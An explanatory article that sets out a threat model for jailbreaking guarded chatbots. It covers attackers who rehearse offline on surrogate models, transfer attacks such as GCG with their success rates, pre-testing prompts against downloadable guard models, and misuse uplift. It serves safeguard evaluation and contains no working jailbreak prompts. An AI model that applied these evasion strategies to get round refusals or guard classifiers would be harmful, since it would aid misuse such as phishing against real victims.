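# The black-box, single-turn attacker who prepares offline: a threat model for language model misuse

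## What is this threat model, and where does it come from?

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or fraud. People who want that help try to word their requests so that the model gives it anyway. Security researchers describe such people with a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, what he knows, what he can do and what resources he has, as well as what the defender can see and do in response. In this threat model, the attacker can reach the guarded model only by typing text and gets a single exchange per attempt, but he can prepare beforehand on his own computer for as long as he likes.

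Suppose a man wants a commercial chatbot to write phishing emails, messages that trick people into handing over their passwords. He expects it to refuse if he asks outright, so he spends three weeks at home testing versions of his request on a language model that anyone can download. He changes the framing and tries again several hundred times. One small program estimates how suspicious each draft looks, and another estimates how much it differs from what he wants. The company behind the chatbot has no record of this work. On the last evening, he opens a new conversation with the chatbot, pastes in one message and reads the reply.

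The commercial chatbot is the attacker's target, and the model on his desk is a surrogate, a stand-in on which he can make failed attempts in private. His three weeks of drafting are offline iteration, and the message he pastes is a submission. The attack is single-turn because no conversation comes before that message.

### What guards the target, and what counts as breaking it

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, some of it harmful. Developers then train it further on example answers and on human ratings of its own answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), partly so that it declines harmful requests. This refusal training discourages harmful answers but may not remove the ability to produce them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attackers who try to recover or re-enable what the training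 has suppressed.

Many systems add a guard model as a second layer. This is a separate classifier, usually much smaller than the target model, that screens prompts, replies or both and blocks what looks harmful. Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, both from Meta, are common examples that anyone can download and run. NIST counts such screening as extra assurance but warns that guard models can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they protect.

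A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, put this formally. Let P be a harmful request that the model M would normally refuse, and let T be whatever rewriting the attacker applies to it. The attacker sends T(P), the model returns M(T(P)), and the jailbreak succeeds if

Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true.

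The judge is a model, rule or person that decides whether the reply does what the attacker wanted. It compares the reply with P, the original request, and never looks at T(P), the disguised version, because a good disguise can make T(P) look very different from P. An attack therefore fails if the reply does not fulfil P, even if the model did not refuse.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals, or of attempts, that the judge marks as successful, so 30 successes on 100 goals is a rate of 30%. In nearly all published work, the judge is a program (Gao, 2026, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*). Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, note that early judges, which searched replies for telltale keywords, often misjudged them, and that the language models that have replaced them still mark some failures as successes and some successes as failures. These errors make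 every success rate in this literature uncertain.

The attacker in the story uses two helper programs. The one that rates suspicion is a harmfulness classifier, which takes a text and returns an estimated probability that it is unsafe. It is much like a guard model, except that the attacker runs it. The other uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers that serve as the coordinates of a point. The model is trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. Two texts can be compared by taking the cosine of the angle between their lists. By the model's measure, a value near 1 means that the texts are nearly the same in meaning, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common. An attacker can use this to check that a heavily rewritten request keeps its original meaning.

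Attackers also differ in their access to the system. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, while a black-box attacker has little or none and may only be able to send queries. Grey-box covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters (also called weights), which are the learned numbers inside the model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a no-box category for an attacker who cannot query the system at all. For language models, Luo and Han use a fairly strict definition of black-box, in which the attacker reads the text of the reply but sees no weights, no gradients (which indicate how a small change to the input would shift the output) and no scores for candidate words.

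The attacker has black-box access to the target model and white-box access to a surrogate model, which he can inspect, measure and query a million times, so neither label fully describes him. Most of this threat model's unusual features come from that combination.

### Why a claim of robustness needs a threat model

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot is robust to jailbreaks. If the claim covers every attacker, it is false, because someone who can alter the stored weights can make the model do anything. If the company doesn't specify the attacker, it can dismiss each new break as a kind of attack it never meant to include. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute, and people learn little either way. The paper is mainly about image classifiers,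 but its reasoning does not depend on images.

They say a threat model should state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. On knowledge, they follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which says the defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, even if he cannot see the model itself. This principle can still apply to a black-box attacker, who by definition has not seen the safeguards, if we separate what he can observe through the chat window from what he may have read, guessed or heard.

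In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the British government's AI Security Institute also has developers start by writing down what their safeguards must prevent, preferably along with the threat actors they have in mind and the assumptions they make. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, states that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across different ones. For example, a 60% success rate for someone with access to the weights is not directly comparable to a 20% rate for someone with only a chat window.

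The effort an attack takes also belongs on the list, although researchers have disagreed about how much it matters. Classical security measures a system by its work factor, the computing effort needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) applies this idea to language models, using the example of two models that both fall to every attack within the allowed number of queries, but one takes ten times the effort to break. A plain success rate scores them as equally unsafe. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a critique of defences for image classifiers, remarks that if breaking one defence takes a second and breaking another takes ten, robustness has not increased. Both points hold, because the effect of a tenfold increase depends on the starting point and the attacker's resources. An increase from one second to ten deters nobody, but an increase from one month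 to ten probably deters most people.

An attacker who prepares offline has two separate budgets, one for computation on his own hardware and one for submissions to the target. The offline computation takes electricity and time, and no provider observes it. Submissions may be few, and each one leaves a trace. A success rate reported with a single budget, usually the number of queries to the target, leaves out the offline computation.

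### From image classifiers to chatbots

The idea of rehearsing an attack on a substitute model is older than chatbots. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked image classifiers that they could reach only over the internet. Their attacker knew nothing about the target's design or training data and saw only the label it gave each picture. The attacker sent the target a small set of pictures and trained a local network on the labels that came back. The attacker then generated new pictures in the directions where the local network's output was changing, had the target label them, and retrained the local network. After some rounds, the local network drew roughly the same boundaries between categories as the target did. Because the attacker had full access to this local copy, they could work out which small distortions would make it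 mislabel a picture, then send the distorted pictures to the target.

A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial inputs. With simpler local models, the same approach produced error rates of 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports that those two attacks took 800 queries each. The approach relies on transfer, which means that an input that fools one model often fools another that has learned a similar task.

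Unlike the man with the phishing emails, the attacker in this work had to build the substitute model by querying the target, and Papernot and colleagues remarked that a great many queries would make the attack easy to detect. Success was also much easier to achieve, because any wrong label counted, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a coherent reply that serves the attacker's purpose.

Automated attacks on text were difficult for some years. Words, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't be changed by tiny amounts, so an attacker has to search through discrete alternatives for a damaging input. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) overcame this difficulty in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), used the gradients of open models to find a string of characters that made those models start to comply when it was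 placed after a harmful request. They tuned each string on 25 requests at once and on several models from the open Vicuna and Guanaco families, so that it would not depend on the quirks of one request or model. Then they sent the strings to commercial chatbots with 388 requests.

| Target in 2023 | Plain request | With the strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
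| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The right-hand column counts a request as a success if any one of up to four strings worked on it, so it overstates the success rate of a single submission. Success rates also varied widely between targets. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models may have resisted the attack poorly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which would make it unusually similar to them.

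The important change in the history of this threat model was the source of the surrogate. In 2016, an attacker had to build one by querying the target repeatedly and copying its behavior. By 2023, he could download a capable model that someone else had trained and prepare the attack on that, so the target's owner would receive no queries from him until the attack was ready.

The strings work much less well against newer models. In 2026, Luo and Han tested the same method on 100 harmful goals, with up to 15 tries at each. It still succeeded on 99% of the goals against GPT-3.5, but on only 15% against GPT-4o and 2% against Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests succeeded on 7% against GPT-4o and 5% against Claude Sonnet 4. Attackers still rehearse locally before making a remote attempt, but more recent ones use fluent, ordinary-looking prose.

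### The statement by Hossain and colleagues

The explicit version of the threat model comes from *The Art of the Jailbreak* (Hossain, Ahad and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces a large collection of jailbreak prompts and a score for ranking them. The attacker wants a safety-trained model to produce material for cyberattacks, in one of 14 categories such as malware, phishing or data theft. He can only send natural-language queries and read the responses. He cannot see the model's parameters, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or the safety mechanisms.

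The attacker has substantial computing power offline and may use local open-source language models, embedding models and harmfulness classifiers to refine his prompts. He rewords a plain harmful request using context, narrative, role or indirection, so that it keeps its intent but looks less alarming. He succeeds when the target model's answer contains explicit or actionable information for the attack. An answer in the form of a story also counts if it conveys knowledge that makes the attack materially easier to carry out.

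Hossain and colleagues leave out longer conversations, in which an attacker wears down a model's refusals step by step, because a single exchange isolates how the model maps an input to an output without the complication of memory. Luo and Han chose the same setting on more practical grounds, since a technique that works under these restrictions also works for an attacker who faces fewer.

The defender in this threat model has only a model with refusal training and lightweight classifiers of the Llama Guard type, which look for lexical cues, simple patterns and coarse signs of meaning. He cannot rewrite users' prompts or observe the attacker's offline work. The paper describes his protection as static while the attacker keeps adapting, and concludes that this creates a "structural asymmetry in favor of the attacker". It adds that the setting reflects the dominant real-world risk for deployed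 models.

The paper assumes both statements more than it tests them. Part of the asymmetry follows from the definition, which gives the attacker private drafts that the defender can't see. How useful those drafts are depends on how well a surrogate predicts the target's behaviour. The paper offers limited help on this point, since it mainly evaluates open-source models and cautions against generalising to proprietary ones. If success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of success on the commercial system, each of the attacker's several hundred drafts provides only weak evidence of what will work.

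The threat model also assumes that the defender has few options. Luo and Han treat modifying the user's prompt as a standard stage of defence, and NIST lists logging, account bans and identity checks among the measures a provider can use. The provider can also test attacks in private and, unlike the attacker, can test them on the target model itself.

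## What exactly may the attacker do, and what is left open?

Hossain and colleagues' threat model leaves some important questions open, above all how often the attacker may use the chat window and whether he may learn from what he sees there.

### Offline drafts, online submissions

As before, P is the harmful request. M now stands for the whole target as the provider runs it, which means the language model, its system prompt and any guard models.

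In the offline phase, the attacker writes drafts d₁, …, dₙ and measures each with local programs. He can feed a draft d to a surrogate S and judge whether the reply, S(d), fulfils P. He uses an embedding model to compute E(d, P), the cosine similarity between the draft and the original request, and a classifier to compute C(d), an estimate of how harmful the draft looks. The threat model sets no limit on n. Let L stand for everything he has learned by the end of this phase, including which drafts failed and anything he found by inspecting the surrogate's weights.

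In the online phase, he sends submissions x₁, x₂ and so on, up to a total of B. Each one opens a fresh conversation and brings back one reply:

yᵢ = M(xᵢ).

The attacker succeeds if Judge(yᵢ, P) = true for at least one of the B replies. Chatbots usually select words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next.

None of the offline measurements involves M. S(d) is a guess at how the target would reply, C(d) is a guess at how its guard would classify the draft, and E(d, P) only compares the draft with the request.

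Security teams already treat this kind of preparation as a separate stage of an attack. MITRE's *AI Attack Staging*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that adversaries can do some of the work offline, which makes it difficult to mitigate. A companion entry, *Create Proxy AI Model*, lists three ways to get a surrogate: train one on representative data, copy the target through its programming interface (API), or take an existing pretrained model. Copying the target requires queries, so it uses up submissions even though the finished copy runs locally. The attacker has complete access only to the surrogate S, which may behave quite differently from the target M, so the entry overstates what proxy models provide when it describes them as simulating complete access to the target.

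The threat model includes how different the attacker's surrogate model may be from the target. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) gives the attacker an open model that is independent of the target in architecture, parameters and training data, and lets him study the open model's internal representations for signs of refusal. Hossain and colleagues don't require this independence, so their attacker could choose a surrogate trained on the target's outputs, as Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's.

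This is what each side can see:

| Information | Attacker | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, local scores and choice of surrogate | Yes | No |
| Submissions, with their account and time | Yes | Yes |
| Released replies | Yes | Yes |
| Guard verdicts, guard scores and withheld text | No | Yes |
| The target's weights and system prompt | No | Yes |

One consequence is that the attacker may not know why he failed. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DOUBTPROBE*, spell this out for a defence that checks each prompt while the target is already writing its answer. The system holds the text back until the check finishes, so the attacker sees only the final outcome. His aim is to find a prompt Q, with reply R, that maximises

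Pr[DEF(Q) = Pass and Judge(R) = true],

where DEF(Q) is the defence's decision. A refusal tells him that the attempt failed but not whether the defence blocked the prompt or the model declined it. At home he can examine the two conditions separately, with a classifier standing in for the defence and a surrogate for the model.

### Single-turn does not mean single submission

"Single-turn" limits each conversation to one prompt and one reply, but it does not limit the number of conversations. For longer attacks, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes the target's reply at turn t as M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁), where qₜ is the new prompt and Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far. In a single-turn attack, that history is always empty, so the reply to a second prompt x₂ does not depend on the first prompt x₁ or its reply y₁.

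The attacker's choice of x₂ can depend on both. If A is his procedure for choosing what to send, then

xᵢ = A(P, L, x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁).

Without the earlier submissions and replies, this shrinks to xᵢ = A(P, L), which describes someone who fixes all his prompts before he opens the chat window. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, call the attacker who uses the replies adaptive and the one who does not non-adaptive. (An adaptive attack can also mean one designed against a particular defence, which is a different matter and needs no feedback from the target.)

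In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has an auxiliary model that writes prompts and an external evaluator that scores the target's replies. The auxiliary model keeps a history of what the attacker has tried and how it scored, but under the threat model each of the target's replies responds to one prompt alone. The attacker must succeed within B queries, and the main experiments set B at 10.

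Extra submissions can also help an attacker who doesn't adapt to the replies, because he can send several drafts or resend the same one in case it gets a better answer. B and adaptivity are therefore separate settings, and a threat model needs to state both.

Hossain and colleagues don't state how many queries the attacker may send or whether he may adapt them to earlier responses. Their attacker submits queries, in the plural, and observes responses, which doesn't rule out rewording a prompt after a refusal. They exclude "iterative weakening of refusal boundaries", but mention it together with multi-turn manipulation, so it most naturally means pressure within one conversation. The iteration they emphasise, however, takes place offline. A reader could reasonably conclude that the attacker gets a single attempt without feedback, or that he gets a thousand and can learn from each response.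 The standard vocabulary doesn't settle the question either, because NIST's *query access* entry covers any ability to send queries to a trained model and obtain its outputs, and gives no number.

### Where other papers draw the line

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tightly restricted attacker. He sends one prompt, once, and may not refine it or adapt it to any particular model. His offline preparation is restricted too, since he never tests drafts on a surrogate model and revises them. For the larger of the study's two prompt sets, a language model turned each request into verse in a single step.

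*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from an industry consortium, also uses a single prompt and reply, which it calls a stateless interaction. Its attacks all come from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the attacker again submits each finished request once, but may use auxiliary models to build it.

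Luo and Han define a single-turn attack as one that succeeds in a single query without conversation history. But they allow between 5 and 80 submissions per harmful goal, depending on the type of attack, and count the goal as achieved if any submission works. They cap submissions because API calls cost money and repeated suspicious queries increase the risk of detection. *SoK*, the survey by Xu and colleagues, lets the black-box attacker see refusals, adapt his prompts repeatedly and use surrogates, and states no limit on submissions.

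| Source | Submissions per request | May replies shape later prompts? | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisconti and colleagues | 1 | No | Rewriting as verse, with no refinement |
| Maple and colleagues | 1 per attack | No | Known attacks only |
| Xu, Ying and colleagues | 1 per finished prompt | No | Auxiliary models allowed |
| Tan and colleagues | B, set at 10 | Yes | Auxiliary model and evaluator |
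| Luo and Han | 5 to 80 | Yes, in some attacks | Surrogates and attacker models allowed |
| Yin and colleagues | No stated limit | Only in a separate test | Prepared prompts, or auxiliary models in that test |
| Xu and colleagues (*SoK*) | No stated limit | Yes | Surrogates allowed |
| Hossain and colleagues | No stated limit | Not stated | Local models, embedding models and classifiers |

Two attackers with the same budget B can differ greatly in how much they learn from the target's responses. Luo and Han give 80 submissions per goal both to Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP), which rewords a request using 40 persuasion techniques, and to Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which develops some drafts and drops others. Xu and colleagues list access and feedback in separate columns of their survey, which shows that TAP needs feedback from the target, whereas PAP can work through its list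 of techniques without it.

Yin and colleagues test defences against two kinds of attacker under one threat model. Most of their comparisons use existing prompts, so that every defence faces the same text. In a separate test, three attack programs revise their prompts against the defended system. A reader who sees only "black-box" in the summary cannot tell which attacker a figure describes.

Preparation is offline only if the attacker runs the auxiliary models himself. Xu, Ying and colleagues build their requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model that Google hosts and that is also one of their 11 targets. This fits their definition, which restricts only the exchange with the victim, but not Hossain's, because the preparation passes through Google's servers. When Gemini is the target, Google is also the defender.

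### Cases that test the definition

#### A refused prompt, reworded in a new chat

The man gets a refusal, opens a new chat and sends a milder version of his request. Zhang and colleagues would class this as a restart, in which a multi-turn attacker returns to an earlier turn, possibly the first, when a conversation is going badly. Under this threat model it is still a single-turn attack, because the new conversation has no history, but the man has made two submissions and the second is adaptive. Sending the milder version in the original chat would fall outside the threat model. So would sending it in a new chat if the chatbot carried memories from one chat into the next, because the new conversation would then have a history.

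#### A prompt bought ready-made

It makes more sense for B to include every submission to the target that shaped the prompt, whoever made it. For example, a buyer may pay for a prompt, paste it in once and get his answer without any preparation. B appears to be 1, but the seller may have tried hundreds of versions on the same target before offering this one. In that case L already contains replies from M, and the attempt is effectively not blind.

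This also affects benchmarks. Luo and Han take many of their templates from earlier papers, and Maple and colleagues collect attacks that practitioners have reported. Even if a benchmark sends such a prompt to the target only once, it can still benefit from other people's trial and error, possibly on an older version of the same model. The provider also has an advantage, because a prompt that has been on sale for a month may already be in its logs.

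#### A guard model that anyone can download

Hossain and colleagues' threat model does not rule out the provider's guard and the attacker's harmfulness classifier being the same program, such as Llama Guard. If they are, C(d) is no longer a guess, and the attacker can compute the guard's exact verdict on a draft as often as he likes. He then has white-box access to one component of an otherwise black-box system.

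For this to work, the attacker has to know which guard the provider uses, in which version, and at what score it blocks a prompt. Hossain and colleagues say that he cannot see the safety mechanisms, and Yin and colleagues rule out access to the classifier's internals. Neither condition excludes an attacker who has guessed the guard correctly and downloaded his own copy. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender should assume that he has. Even then, he can pre-test only a guard that reads prompts alone, because a guard that also reads the reply needs the target's reply, and offline he has only the surrogate's.

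#### An interface that returns scores

Some programming interfaces return more than the model's answer. They can also return the probabilities of candidate words or the reasoning the model writes before answering. Luo and Han's definition of black-box access excludes word probabilities, while Xu and colleagues' survey includes a class of attacks that exploit exposed signals, including the scores of auxiliary classifiers.

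Kaneko and Baldwin offer a way to measure the difference. Let I be the information, in bits, that one reply gives the attacker about the property he is after, such as whether an attack works. Let ε be the chance of failure he will accept. They derive a minimum for the number of queries N:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I.

For an attacker who accepts a 10% chance of failure, log₂(1/ε) is about 3.3. He needs at least 33 or so queries if each reply reveals a tenth of a bit, and four if each reveals a full bit. The experiments covered seven models and three types of attack: jailbreaks, the extraction of system prompts and the recovery of knowledge that developers had tried to delete. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer text, about a hundred when they also saw word probabilities, and a few dozen when they also saw the model's reasoning.

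The probabilities reduced query counts only for the study's adaptive attackers, because the non-adaptive ones did not use them. An attacker who sends one prepared prompt likewise gains nothing from extra information returned with the reply. The formula also has no term for L. It counts the information the target reveals, but an attacker with a good surrogate may know a great deal before he sends anything.

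An interface that returns scores is outside the strict threat model. If a provider offers such an interface alongside its chat window, the attacker can choose either, so the provider has to assess the one that reveals more.

#### Several accounts

If the attacker spreads 20 submissions over 10 accounts, B is still 20, because the budget is counted per person, not per account. The provider, though, may see 10 customers who each sent two odd messages.

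Accounts also complicate the equation yᵢ = M(xᵢ), which assumes that the target treats every submission alike. Luo and Han point out that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts that they have flagged for repeated violations. In that case, the reply depends on what the account sent before, even when the chat is new:

yᵢ = M(xᵢ, hᵢ),

where hᵢ is the account's record at that moment. A new account resets hᵢ unless the provider can link it to the old one. A definition that treats submissions as stateless therefore leaves out stateful monitoring, in which the provider judges a request together with earlier ones, and with it one of the defender's main advantages over someone who needs many attempts.

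### Blind, few submissions, many submissions

These choices leave three attackers who all fit the label "black-box, single-turn, prepares offline".

The *blind* attacker has B = 1, and no reply from the target has influenced his prompt, whether he obtained the reply himself or bought the result from somebody else. He knows about the target only from general reading and from L. The man who spends three weeks at his desk and pastes one message is blind. The attackers in Bisconti and colleagues and in Xu, Ying and colleagues are more or less blind too, although the former doesn't use the surrogate and the latter may prepare on somebody else's server.

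With *few submissions*, B runs from 2 to about 20, and the attacker may revise his prompt after each refusal. The upper limit is a convention, roughly what a patient person could send by hand in an evening. It covers Tan and colleagues' budget of 10 and the smaller of Luo and Han's budgets, 5 and 15. The attacker still has to do most of his searching offline, but he can drop an approach that works on the surrogate and plainly fails on the target.

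With *many submissions*, B ranges from dozens to thousands. The attacker will probably need a program to send them and may need more than one account. Luo and Han's budgets of 36 and 80 fall in this range, as do Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, which stop at 2,000 queries. He leaves the provider a long record of submissions, and he depends much less on his surrogate because he can test his drafts on the target itself.

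## Why attack a guarded model if local models are available?

The attacker in this threat model already has a capable language model, which he uses to rehearse but could also use for the harmful task itself. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually come with refusal training, but an attacker who has the weights can undo it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes only a modest amount of further training. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that someone who runs this leading Chinese model on his own hardware can get round its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks.

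The man who wants phishing emails could therefore remove the refusals from his local model and ask it for the emails directly. Local models easily write persuasive emails, so he probably wasted his three weeks. He needs the target only for tasks that his own model can't do or does noticeably worse.

### Misuse uplift

Brown and colleagues call the target's contribution misuse uplift. They compare a strong model that has safeguards with a weak one that complies with anything, and give both the same harmful tasks. The misuse rate, r, is the share of tasks that a model completes accurately. Uplift is the difference

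Δ = r_attack − r_weak,

where r_attack is the rate for the strong model under attack and r_weak is the rate for the weak model when the attacker simply asks. If a jailbreak gets 70% of tasks out of the target and the local model manages 65% unaided, the attack success rate is 70% but the uplift is only 5 points.

Uplift depends on the attacker. For someone who has no local model and doesn't know how to run one, r_weak is close to zero, and an ordinary chatbot may help him a lot. The attacker who prepares offline has a much higher baseline by definition.

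### Building a test that can detect uplift

To measure uplift, a benchmark needs tasks that weak models fail, since an attacker could otherwise use a weak model instead of the target. Guarded models must refuse these tasks, or the attacker could get answers without a jailbreak. A strong model without safeguards must be able to answer them, so that evaluators can distinguish a failed jailbreak from a question that was too hard.

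Existing test sets rarely meet all these conditions. For example, WMDP is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing, so an attacker would not have to disguise them.

Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones on the same topics, which produced 4,800 candidates. They put these to three strong models that were willing to answer (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1) and kept the 4,042 on which all three agreed. Safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. The last filter kept only questions that two weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four runs out of five. That left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates. An appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in all, which would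 make the yield lower. The same method produced 15 questions on cybersecurity, where uplift was more modest.

Brown and colleagues checked whether the new biology questions were hard because they required ability in biology. They ranked ten models by general ability in biology and compared that ranking with the models' scores on the questions. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. For WMDP's biology questions, it was 0.11.

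The benchmark has two weaknesses. Its answer key rests on agreement between models, so an error that all three share becomes the official answer. The last filter also guarantees a low baseline for the two models that did the filtering, and another local model may do far better. Brown and colleagues tested this with larger open-weight models, using an attack that splits each question into innocent-looking parts:

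| Attacker's local model | Alone | With help from GPT-5 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 points |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | 37 points |

With the small Qwen2.5-7B, which does little better than guessing, the same kind of attack on GPT-5 reached 45.3%. An attacker with either of the larger Qwen models would have done better using that model alone. Brown and colleagues attribute Llama's low baseline partly to refusals, which a determined attacker would have removed first, so the Llama result may not be a true exception. The zero for Qwen3 may slightly understate what GPT-5 adds, since a Qwen3 model helped to set the answer key. Even so, how much an attacker gains from the target depends on what the attacker already has.

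### What high scores on easy benchmarks mean

Most jailbreak papers use much easier tasks. HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, has sections on chemical and biological weapons and on cybercrime. Brown and colleagues tested a range of models on these sections with a simple, fixed jailbreak. Most of the models, including relatively weak ones, scored above 80%.

If a local model scores 80% on a set of requests, no attack can provide more than 20 points of uplift on those requests. An attack that succeeds on 90% of them against a commercial chatbot provides at most 10. It still shows that the safeguards failed, which the provider needs to know, and it might also work on harder requests. But the 90% figure is a poor measure of how much more harm the attacker can do, and an attack that scores 40% on questions no local model can answer may be far more serious.

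The kinds of cyberattack in Hossain and colleagues' threat model probably vary widely in difficulty. Phishing emails are among the easy requests, but new malware that gets past a well-defended network may not be.

### What an attack costs in capability

Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. If the model has to piece together a scattered question and encode its reply, it has more chances to make mistakes.

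*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a paper on Anthropic's safeguards, measured this loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. It used two attacks that break up the request and make the model obscure its output. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly when asked plainly, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the more damaging attack cut the model's lead over chance from about 49 percentage points to about 7.

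Suppose the attacker's local model scores 50% on such questions. With no loss in accuracy, Claude Opus 4 would give him an uplift of 24.2 points, but under the two attacks the uplift is −17.7 and −1 points. Neither attack would help him on these questions, even if it got past the safeguards every time.

He may not notice, either. A refusal is obvious, but a wrong answer can look just like a right one, especially to someone who is asking because he doesn't know. This difference matters for the uplift formula, which treats a refusal and a wrong answer alike. In practice, an attacker who meets a refusal can go back to his local model. Suppose the attack gets through on a share p of tasks, the target's answers are then right with probability t, and the local model is right with probability w. If the target refuses easy and hard tasks equally often, using both models gives him a success rate of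 pt + (1 − p)w, and his gain over working alone is

p(t − w).

If p is 50%, t is 80% and w is 50%, the attacker gains 15 points, but Brown and colleagues' formula gives an uplift of −10 points. Their measure can therefore understate the value of a partly successful attack. More submissions may raise p, but they don't help while t is below w.

CAISI found a similar loss with a different measure. It took malicious cyber requests, picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model, and counted the relevant details in the replies. The jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in replies from GLM-5.2, the Chinese model it assessed.

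Cunningham and colleagues stress how much the two attacks differed, and expect attackers to find others that cause smaller losses. Both attacks were also unusually contorted. A fluent rewording that lets the model answer in plain English would probably cause a smaller loss.

### Which tasks still leave room for uplift

A score of 50% for local models is well out of date. CAISI measured GLM-5.2, which has been publicly downloadable since June 2026, at 91.4% on GPQA Diamond. That is 17 points above Claude Opus 4's score without an attack, so an attacker with GLM-5.2 has no reason to attack Claude Opus 4 for help with such questions. The comparison is rough because different teams ran the two tests.

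CAISI also tested newer closed models, whose weights the developers keep to themselves. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and CAISI ran the capability tests with its system-level safeguards switched off. Its lead over GLM-5.2 is therefore roughly what an attacker would gain from a jailbreak that always worked and cost nothing:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Room for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4.1 points |
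| FrontierScience (olympiad problems) | 74.5% | 79.0% | 4.5 points |
| ExploitBench (exploiting browser flaws) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 19.3 points |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 31.2 points |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 36.3 points |

An attack that lowered accuracy by 5 points would eliminate the guarded model's advantage on the science tests but leave most of it on the others. CAISI did not test any model with its refusals removed, so the table assumes that removing them does not lower GLM-5.2's accuracy.

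The gaps are widest in hacking and software, where the models often work through many steps with tools. The table therefore overstates how much a single-turn attacker would gain from the target. In a plain chat window he gets one reply, and he can't use most of the target's advantage unless the target is an agent that carries out a whole project from one instruction.

A guarded model can provide some uplift even over an equally capable local model. Brown and colleagues point out that a provider may run the same weights a hundred times faster than an attacker with one slow machine, or connect its model to search tools and private data that the attacker can't otherwise reach. Speed matters much more for an agent that has to try many approaches than for a single answer.

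### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure for the gap between open-weight and closed models. It measures the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the gap was 93 days. The gap had been 64 days when the model's weights came out in November, and by this method it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

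Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag averaged four months from January through May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks models can complete. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier.

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models' lag behind the frontier in hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

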